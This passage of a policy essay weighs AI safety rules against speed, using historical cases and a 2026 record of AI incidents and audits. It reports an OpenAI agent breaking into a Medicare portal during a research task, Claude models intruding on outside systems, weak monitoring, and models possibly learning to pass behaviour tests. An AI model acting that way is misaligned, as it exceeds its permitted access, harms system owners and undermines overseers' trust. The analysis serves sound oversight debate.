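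The finding has held up with more data. *Data for: Growth still is good for the poor* (Kraay, 2016) describes an update covering 121 countries, in which the incomes of the poorest two-fifths also rose at the same rate as the average. According to Brookings' *Growth and Income of the Poor*, the share of income going to the poorest fifth, averaged across 118 countries, rose very slightly in the 2000s.

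Lübker, Smith and Weeks (2000), in *Growth and the Poor*, called the original study's equations theoretically unsound and its data seriously flawed. Oxfam (2000), in *Growth with Equity Is Good for the Poor*, objected that the study refuted a view hardly anyone held, that growth is bad for the poor, while ignoring how much the distribution of income affects their chances. Weisbrot, Baker and colleagues (2000), in *Growth May Be Good for the Poor*, asked whether the policies the World Bank recommended raised growth at all. A later critic, in CSAE's *Beyond the Breakpoint*, found flaws in the study using its own data and method, but admitted that any result from comparing countries this way should be treated with caution.

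None of this makes it likely that growth usually leaves the poor behind, but the pattern might not survive AI. In the countries and decades that Dollar and Kraay studied, employers needed workers, and most people lived mainly from their work. If AI lowered the labour share as far as some of the models described earlier predict, the reason for the pattern could disappear. Some of the surveys also measured household spending or after-tax income, which already reflect taxes and benefits. Some people cite the poor's steady share of income to oppose distributive safeguards, but that share may depend partly on those safeguards.

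### Engels' pause

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the usual counterexample. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. If wages had kept pace, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30% more. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

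Allen explains both periods with one mechanism. Inventions such as mechanical spinning made it profitable to build factories, and the growing towns needed houses and roads. All this took capital, which was scarce, and employers had few ways to use extra labour instead. The rate of profit therefore rose from about 10% to over 20%. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits meant more investment. By the mid-nineteenth century Britain had built up enough capital for its new technology, and wages began to rise with output.

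Population growth made the pause in wages worse, because each new worker needed equipment and housing. When Allen removed population growth from his model, the pause disappeared. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly, so its growth alone can't explain the pause.

This explanation gives supporters of speed a good argument. If profits paid for the investment that later raised wages, a heavy tax on factory owners in 1810 might have prolonged the pause. Allen thinks wages could not have kept up with output, because investment could rise only if owners received more income. A tax would have done less damage if the government had invested the money. A public fund that held shares in the factories and reinvested part of its profits could have given workers a stake without reducing investment as much.

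Historians disagree about how large the pause was, mainly because they disagree about wages. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, lists several estimates for 1780 to 1840:

| Wage estimate | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|
| Feinstein, which Allen quotes | 12% |
| Allen's own revision of Feinstein | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also puts the rise in output per worker at about 38%, not 46%. On Clark's figures, wages therefore rose faster than output per worker, and there was no pause over the period as a whole. Allen rejects Clark's price index but says that even Clark's data show a milder pause within the period. In *Unreal wages*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) used the pay of workers hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year day labourers worked. They concluded that estimates based on daily wages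 understate workers' incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their data or Clark's.

Crafts's main correction doesn't depend on that choice. Allen had found that labour's share of national income fell from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860. Crafts used the same wages but adjusted them for the prices of everything Britain produced, rather than what workers bought, and found that labour's share rose slightly to 60%. The two measures differ because Britain's factory goods, such as cotton cloth, fell in price faster than what workers bought. Profits did take a larger share of income, but most of that gain came out of landowners' share. An employer's wage bill could therefore keep up with the value of what he sold while his workers' living standards hardly improved.

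Crafts is more struck by how slowly productivity grew, at a little under 0.4% a year in the 60 years after 1770. He considers even the small rise in wages a good outcome, because population growth that fast would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier times. In *Considering the Counterfactual*, Crafts and Mills also attribute slow wage growth largely to the rise in population. Crafts advises economists to look elsewhere for an example of rapid automation badly hurting labour's share of income.

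Averages can also hide a group that lost badly. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that real wages for cotton weavers did not rise for decades, although cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. Automation also pushed workers into unhealthy factories where supervisors watched them closely, and wage figures don't measure these conditions. The economist David Ricardo first believed that machinery would help workers but later changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles.

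The catch-up took between a few decades and most of a century. Crafts estimates that workers' living standards had nearly caught up with output by 1850, while Allen estimates that labour's share of income returned to its late eighteenth-century level only around 1900. Even the shorter period was long compared with a working life, since a weaver who was 20 in 1800 would have been 70 in 1850.

### What ended the pause

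Allen attributes the change to capital catching up with technology. His model reproduces its timing without including unions, votes or factory laws. But a model can fit the data while omitting something that mattered, and other explanations can be checked against the dates.

Until 1824 the law banned workers from joining together to demand higher pay. Most working men could not vote before the reforms of 1867 and 1884, and unions gained secure legal status only in 1871. Yet in Allen's data real wages were already growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, after no growth in the previous 30 years. The vote and the 1871 law came too late to have started this growth, though the repeal of the ban on unions may have helped.

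Bargaining power fits the later period better. From 1860 to 1900 wages grew by 1.61% a year, faster than output per worker, which grew by only 1.03%. But cheap American grain was also lowering the price of bread. Acemoglu and Johnson think wages are unlikely to rise when workers can't push for a share of higher productivity, but the timing of British wage growth doesn't show how much of the gain came from bargaining power.

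They also argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for people or enough extra hiring in related industries. The railways provided both from the 1830s, employing drivers, signalmen and clerks. But the railways were also a huge investment of capital, so we can't use the British record to separate this explanation from Allen's.

Neither explanation guarantees that wages would recover the same way with AI. Capital and new tasks could raise wages in Britain because production still required workers, which would not be true in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy. A government that waited for a similar recovery would be assuming that AI leaves plenty of work that only people can do.

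AI could also spread much faster than steam did. A quick transition might shorten the pause, since investors today can raise in a year what British factory owners took decades to save. But it would leave less time for children to train for different work from their parents', which is how many families adjusted in the nineteenth century.

### Medicines after thalidomide

The most influential evidence that safety rules can do harm comes from medicine. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere prescribed from the late 1950s, including for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies were born with severe deformities because their mothers had taken it. The scandal helped persuade the United States Congress to pass the 1962 drug amendments. Companies already had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The amendments also required them to prove that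 it worked, gave the FDA control over human trials, and removed the deadline for the agency's decisions.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the average number of new chemical drugs introduced each year fell from 41.5 in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments, he modeled how market size had affected the number of new drugs before they passed. The model predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

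To test whether the law had mostly kept out useless drugs, Peltzman looked at sales of drugs introduced before 1962. If many of them had been useless, he reasoned, doctors would soon have stopped prescribing them and sales would have collapsed after a few years. Sales mostly held up, so he concluded that the law had saved patients little money on bad drugs and cost them far more by depriving them of good ones. He estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all prescriptions, or $250 million to $500 million a year at the time.

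Other evidence pointed to delay. Cato Institute's *Rx* describes a comparison of new drugs in Britain and the United States, covering nine areas of medicine between 1962 and 1979. Three to four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many arrived first in Britain.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model couldn't explain. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious, and researchers might have already made the easiest discoveries. Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which faced the same problems but didn't require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research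 fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Using a method designed to err on the low side, they estimated that the American law had roughly doubled the cost of each new drug, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase.

Peltzman exaggerated the law's effect, but it was still large. His estimate of its benefits is less reliable. Patients who take a useless pill often get better anyway, so doctors can go on prescribing it for years in good faith, which is why carefully controlled trials are needed. When the FDA later reviewed medicines approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about 1,050 of roughly 3,440 products ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older drugs, and Peltzman's main estimates left such combinations out.

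Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call the 1962 law a second and worse tragedy, because it would have done little or nothing to prevent the first. Their article, published by the Cato Institute (2024), cites two drug researchers who thought even the new tests would probably have missed the danger, because common laboratory animals did not reveal it and a typical trial was too small.

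But as Peltzman notes, the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the older law. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, asked the company for more safety data for over a year, until reports of deformed babies arrived from Europe. The delay protected American families even though no test had found the problem. The thalidomide case therefore supports checking safety before sale, while Peltzman's study is mainly evidence about the rules added in 1962, especially the requirement to prove that a drug works. Few proposed AI rules would require developers to prove that a product is useful before selling it.

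The drug record suggests that an AI regulator would tend to be too cautious. Officials who fear blame will worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one, because a child harmed by a bad drug is visible, while a patient who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner can't be identified. A regulator that had to publish an estimate of the harm caused by each delay would have some reason to worry about delays too.

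Copying the drug system for AI would be a mistake, though, because drugs change slowly. Grabowski and colleagues put the average FDA review at 27 months after 1967. The molecule did not change during the review, but an AI model would be long out of date by the end of it. Waiting for reports from abroad, which worked for thalidomide, also fails when a company releases a model in most of the world on the same day. Releasing it to a small group first would restore some of that protection.

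### Flying under strict rules

Airlines expanded under some of the strictest safety rules of any industry. The American government has certified aircraft and licensed pilots since the 1920s, and most countries now do the same. Airlines worldwide carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

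The growth of air travel under strict safety rules shows that such rules don't necessarily stop a technology from spreading. People are also more willing to fly when they trust that the aircraft won't crash. But this doesn't prove that the rules caused the growth, because jet engines and rising incomes would have attracted passengers anyway, and lighter rules might have made tickets cheaper.

In 1978 the US Congress ended government control of airline fares and routes but kept the safety rules. Competition increased, fares fell and flying continued to get safer. A country that wants faster AI progress could likewise first consider loosening rules that protect existing companies from competition, such as licences reserved for established professions.

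The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of what can go wrong when oversight weakens. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model, and the American regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, then grounded it for 20 months after the second.

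Aviation is a good guide to handling AI mistakes that are limited and visible, such as a medical program that misreads one kind of scan. Investigators can find the cause and require every hospital to fix it. A crash investigation prevents many later accidents partly because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for decades. But an AI company may replace its model before investigators have finished studying it. Regulators can also ground every 737 MAX in the world, but nobody can recall an AI model that people have downloaded to their own computers.

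### Why nuclear power stalled

People who fear overregulation often cite nuclear power. American utilities ordered many reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s, then almost stopped. Some of the electricity that reactors might have supplied came from coal, which by common estimates has killed hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution. If safety rules caused the drop in orders, they may have led to far more deaths than they prevented.

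Regulation raised the cost of building nuclear plants. The Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, describes how changing standards in the 1970s and 1980s forced builders to redo work on half-finished plants. But it finds the effect of regulation hard to separate from the effects of bad management and design decisions. It also notes that some rules followed accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that burned cables in a room below the control room.

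Costs had started rising much earlier. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that found that they rose 15% to 20% between March 1967 and March 1968. More expensive labour and materials accounted for about six percentage points of the increase. Higher interest rates, longer construction schedules and changing safety requirements also contributed. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 turned more of the public against nuclear power.

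Construction usually gets cheaper as builders gain experience, but Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found the opposite for American nuclear plants. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* used five decades of data to show that later plants cost more than the first ones of the same design. Indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision may have been a response to regulation, so the figure doesn't cleanly separate the effect of regulation from other causes.

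Comparisons between countries also suggest that management affects the cost of building nuclear plants. Contrary Magazine's *3 Reasons Nuclear Power Plants Are More Expensive in the West* reports on an MIT study that put costs at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt in South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, and above $8,000 in the West. The researchers blamed project design and construction management much more than regulation.

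The clearest lesson from nuclear power for AI is that changing a rule halfway through a project can cost more than a strict rule known from the start. A developer can plan for a 30-day test, but not for a regulator that demands a different test after the first one is finished. Yet the dangers of AI change quickly, so the rules will have to change too. A partial solution is to fix the length of the test in law and let experts update what it covers.

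Delay is much less expensive for an AI company than for a reactor builder. A half-built reactor earns nothing while interest accumulates on billions of dollars, whereas an AI developer can keep selling its previous model during a month of testing. Data centres are closer to reactors because they are also large construction projects, but most proposed safety tests apply to the models and don't delay construction.

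## The record of AI safeguards: what they cost and what weak ones allow

Safety laws for advanced AI are so new that most figures for their cost are estimates. The best-known estimate for large developers comes from the writer Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He concludes that current proposals would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model.

### One percent, or far more

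Alexander put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at about $5 million and $15 million. A company paying higher salaries might need $25 million to do similar work. He expected training a model like GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden was complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% for the total. He allowed perhaps another 1% for future rules on outside audits and chip tracking. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, had also argued that testing costs too little, relative to training, to slow innovation.

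The percentage depends heavily on the cost of training. For a model that cost $2.5 billion to train, the same testing would add 1%, or 10% if the testing cost were multiplied by ten to account for delay and complexity.

Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts the direct costs but thinks they are the wrong thing to count. Facebook's legal department employs about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 staff, or 2.5%, but he argues that it slows the business by much more than that. Compliance work can hold up everyone else's work, and it may put off the young researchers AI companies most want to hire. Scott Alexander replied that his tenfold increase already covered this. Krishnan answered that friction limits how fast an organisation can move, rather than acting like a fixed-percentage tax.

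Neither has measured the friction. Krishnan acknowledges that Facebook's lawyers also prevent expensive mistakes. Most of the lawyers' work has nothing to do with safety tests.

METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before Anthropic released it, under an unpaid agreement. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. If the release waited the full two weeks, the delay was equivalent to about 9% growth in models' time horizon at the current pace of progress. That matters more than 1% of the training cost, so Krishnan is right to focus on time rather than money.

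But the company can run its own final checks during the same two weeks, and its researchers can keep using the model, so outside testing delays customers' access more than it delays the next model. Two weeks is also much shorter than the 27 months that American drug reviews used to take.

### Rules for everyday uses

Small organisations can find compliance harder because they spread the fixed costs over less business. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies many of its duties to "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets welfare benefits. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5% to 9% of the system's value. Organisations using such a system might also spend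 €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, estimated the total cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures replied that this was much too high, because the largest costs applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required checks. Both estimates are older than ChatGPT, and they are forecasts rather than records of what companies have spent.

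The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A delay spares companies from having to guess what the standards will require, but job applicants rejected by faulty software could wait 16 months longer for protection. Separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Google make, started in August 2025. Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

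Alexander, who defends safety rules for large developers, is much more worried about laws like the Colorado AI Act of 2024. As passed, it required organisations that use AI for important decisions to check every year for discrimination, tell the people affected and let them appeal. He expects some small businesses and charities to give up on AI rather than comply, and no estimate of training costs would include that loss.

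He has identified a different kind of slowdown. A hospital's appeals procedure may stop the hospital from using the current frontier model, though it doesn't delay the next one, and patients gain nothing from a model their hospital doesn't use. But such laws also protect people least able to cope with a mistake, such as families on benefits. So there is a good case for simplifying the paperwork for small users, but a weak one for abolishing the right to appeal.

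### What the American state laws require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has covered companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. The law sets no limit on how risky a model may be, and no official has to approve a release.

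New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold and also requires published safety plans. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

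AI development has not visibly slowed since SB 53 took effect. METR's time horizons were doubling faster in November 2026 than in earlier years, and development had also sped up at Anthropic, a Californian company, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If the law had badly hampered developers, these figures should show some sign of it.

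We can't rule out that SB 53 slowed AI releases slightly, because we can't observe 2026 without it. But the leading companies were already doing most of what the law requires, so it required few changes that could have delayed them. For the same reason, it may have added little safety so far. The audits in Illinois will be a better test of whether a state can require something new without delaying releases.

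The delays companies have described came mostly from their own decisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, listed safety steps that had been "very costly to us commercially", including strict filters against help with biological weapons and a delay to an earlier Mythos model. Amodei was defending the company's record, so he had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice, but safeguards that turn away customers or postpone sales do cost money.

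Weak safeguards can also cause delay. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. Better precautions might have avoided this delay, so it should be counted against weak safeguards.

### Nineteen days in June

The most abrupt delay of the year came from the federal government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to block every foreign national from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

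*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the models' vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards, and the models returned on July 1.

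Users lost access to the two models for 19 days. Anthropic's weaker models stayed available, as did its competitors' models, so most people could keep working with a slightly worse model. But when progress is this fast, even a short interruption takes up a large part of a model's useful life. METR published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 84 days after its assessment of Mythos 5. If the new version went on sale that day, Mythos 5 was unavailable for almost a quarter of the time it was the newest model in its line.

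Companies and officials learned that the government could stop a model within days of its release, and that Anthropic could add safeguards in less than three weeks. Outsiders learned much less because the government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. By October, it had also not published its framework for examining new models before release, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Other developers therefore had no public standard to follow to avoid the same treatment.

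Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. If so, it may have protected very little even while it lasted.

Both sides could easily read too much into the episode. No catastrophe followed the models' return, but there might have been none without the order either. The episode also doesn't show how burdensome an ordinary safety test is, because the order was an emergency measure that sorted users by nationality instead of by how they used the model. Only a record of many releases, with the length of each delay, the faults testers found and the harm that followed, could show whether such delays are worthwhile.

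A test before release would at least have been less disruptive, since customers can't build their work around a model they don't have yet, but it might not have found the fault. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5 before release, but it measured the model's ability to do software and research tasks and didn't look for the kind of vulnerability that alarmed the government.

### The Medicare breach

On June 19, a week after the order to Anthropic, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent was working inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health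 agency, then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files.

The known damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or reached patients' records or other personal information. But OpenAI took almost eight weeks, until August 12, to document the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past runs. It then waited another four weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email, three months after the breach itself.

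Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. His government at first knew less about the breach than the company responsible for it, and now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

Quicker reporting would have helped Australia without delaying any product, but SB 53, which sets a 15-day deadline, probably wouldn't have required it. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, and companies report to Californian officials rather than to a foreign victim. A test before public release wouldn't have caught this agent either, because OpenAI was using it internally. A safeguard against this kind of accident would have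 to cover how companies use their models before selling them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar accidents, in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three of the cases but missed the fourth, which dated from January. The company discovered that one in August, while collecting records to share with METR for an outside review.

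Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, which suggests that such accidents are rare. But the company took about seven months to find the January case, so companies may be slow to notice them.

### Low risk because of limited ability

These accidents would matter more if the models could do greater damage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as of July 2026 as low. The reviewers' best guess was that this rating was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".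 Material that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model is capable of causing one, it acts on harmful aims, and the safeguards fail to stop it. With invented chances of 1%, 20% and 50%, the overall risk is 0.1%. If rapid progress produces better models that raise the first figure to 50%, and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 5%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the safeguards would have to fail only 1% of the time instead of half the time.

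A company that relies on its models' limited abilities for safety has to improve its safeguards as those limits disappear, and faster progress leaves less time to do it. Weakening the rules because progress is rapid would weaken the safeguards while the limits are also disappearing. This reasoning applies to abilities such as hacking, deceiving people and doing AI research without supervision. Not every improvement calls for a new rule, since a model that writes better advertisements is no more able to cause a catastrophe.

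METR's other reviews suggest that the limits on what models can do are already receding. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed because the model couldn't do the work, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still rated the risk from the July models as low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

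Measuring the limits of AI models is also getting harder. METR gave Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks to find out quickly what the model couldn't do, but could not establish an upper limit. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in open-ended work, weaknesses that developers are trying hard to remove.

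The October review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on the risk report that Anthropic wrote for internal use. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage. It did neither, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is in a weak position. METR expects better terms in future.

### The case that safeguards prevent little

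More than a billion people use AI, and the worst accidents described so far exposed some files and embarrassed some companies. Critics of regulation can fairly ask why such a widely used technology needs new rules when it has done so little damage. This record is strong evidence that chatbots do not often harm people who use them for ordinary tasks, such as drafting letters or practising English, because with so many users, frequent harm would have been obvious.

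The record is much less informative about rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 1% in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared, there would have been a 96% chance of avoiding one throughout. At 10% a year, the chance would still have been 66%. Four years without one are therefore only about one and a half times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher. Most of those years also involved models that couldn't have caused a catastrophe, so they provide little evidence about the models of 2027.

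A better complaint is that some rules produce documents without making anyone safer. Cotra points out that AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could check, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own plan can't tell whether the plan would work.

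Companies can also meet a legal duty with a weaker document. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety, complained that Anthropic had written a separate compliance framework alongside its main safety policy, and that the framework had no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. This is a risk with any law that requires companies to publish a plan but lets them decide what is in it.

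But Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 was useful paperwork. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further admissions, including a case where agents had access to sensitive resources with no monitoring or restrictions. Customers and legislators would probably never have heard about these problems without the report.

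Krishnan advises arguing about particular rules instead of being for or against regulation. He thinks transparency, whistleblower protection and pre-release testing can all help, but he distrusts vague requirements because regulators tend to expand them and seldom take them back. By that standard, an incident-reporting deadline is a good rule because a company either meets it or doesn't, while a duty to "consider" every possible harm is too vague.

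Supporters of speed also argue that AI strengthens cyber defence. The flaw in the Medicare portal existed before OpenAI's agent found it, and a criminal might have found it first. OpenAI's report allowed Services Australia to confirm the flaw and start fixing it. But an agent working with the agency's permission could have found the same flaw without breaking in.

This is a good reason to give defenders powerful models early, but a weaker one for releasing those models to everyone at once. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their own software before the public had a model that strong. Epoch AI later concluded that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders also need time to act on a flaw once it is found. Services Australia took five days to confirm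 the one in the Medicare portal, even after OpenAI had told it where to look, and an attacker with the same model could have exploited the flaw in that time.

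## Rivalry with other companies and China: whether slowing down backfires

Giving defenders a powerful model first helps only until somebody else releases one just as good, and any safeguard that takes time has the same weakness. If a careful company spends three months testing and its competitors don't, the public still gets an untested model from a different company. The careful company loses customers, and with them money for safety research and influence over the rest of the industry. The danger is greater between countries, because a government that falls behind might face cyberattacks or weapons it can't stop. A company or country that slows down alone could therefore leave the risk unchanged and give power to those who worry about it least.

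### Why both sides cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

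In a race between two teams with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, neither team knows its own or the other's capability. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no disaster. If one drops to 80% safety, its chance of finishing first rises to 68%, but its chance of doing so without a disaster is 0.68 × 0.8, or about 54%. The table gives each team's chance of building an AI that works.

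| | B takes full precautions | B cuts safety to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| A takes full precautions | A 50%, B 50% | A 32%, B 54% |
| A cuts safety to 80% | A 54%, B 32% | A 40%, B 40% |

A and B each do better by cutting safety, whatever the other does. So both cut, and each ends up with 40% instead of the 50% it would have had if both had been careful. At 80% safety, each still has a reason to cut a little more. They stop at 50% safety, where a further cut would lose as much as it gained and the chance of disaster is one in two.

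With *n* teams, the level at which they stop is

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Five teams would stop at 20% safety. Two teams with half the enmity would take full precautions.

If both teams in the example can see how capable each of them is, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions for fear of being overtaken. The leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by *e*. In this model, a large lead makes the world safer only because the leader uses it to take precautions, so a country that drops its precautions to protect its lead loses that benefit.

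In the model, caution also lowers the risk of disaster against a rival who won't change. If the rival stays at 50% safety and the other team matches it, the chance of disaster is 50%. If the other team takes full precautions instead, the rival wins seven times out of eight, but the chance of disaster still falls to 44%. The risk is lowest, at just under 43%, when the other team chooses about 83% safety. A team can therefore be slightly too careful, because its precautions only matter if it wins, but copying the reckless rival is much worse.

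That calculation assumes that only the disaster matters. Against this rival, a team at full safety succeeds 12.5% of the time, and 25% if it matches the rival's recklessness. Someone who thinks a Chinese success would be as bad as a catastrophe will therefore match it. Much of the argument about racing depends on the value of *e*, which people rarely state.

### What inspection would change

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way to avoid the bad outcome, but don't model how anyone would check that the teams were keeping them. The table shows what checking would have to achieve. Suppose both teams promise full precautions, and inspectors might catch a team that cheats before the race ends.

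If a team caught cutting safety has to leave the race, an 8% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. Cheating would give it a 54% chance of winning if it weren't caught, and 92% of that is slightly less than the 50% chance it would have had honestly. If the only consequence is that the other team cuts its safety too, the chance of being caught has to be about 31%. If the cheat only has to restore its precautions, cheating improves its odds unless the inspectors are certain to catch it. Inspectors therefore need some power to punish, but it can be modest if they are good at catching cheats.

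Inspectors should report whether a company follows the rules without disclosing how far ahead it is, because revealing its lead could make the race more dangerous.

Real AI companies compete repeatedly rather than in a single race. They release several models a year, so a company that cheats in the spring may face retaliation in the autumn, which gives it more reason not to cheat. On the other hand, the race model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's agent got into an Australian government portal when no company had won the race.

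### Abiri's case against deregulation

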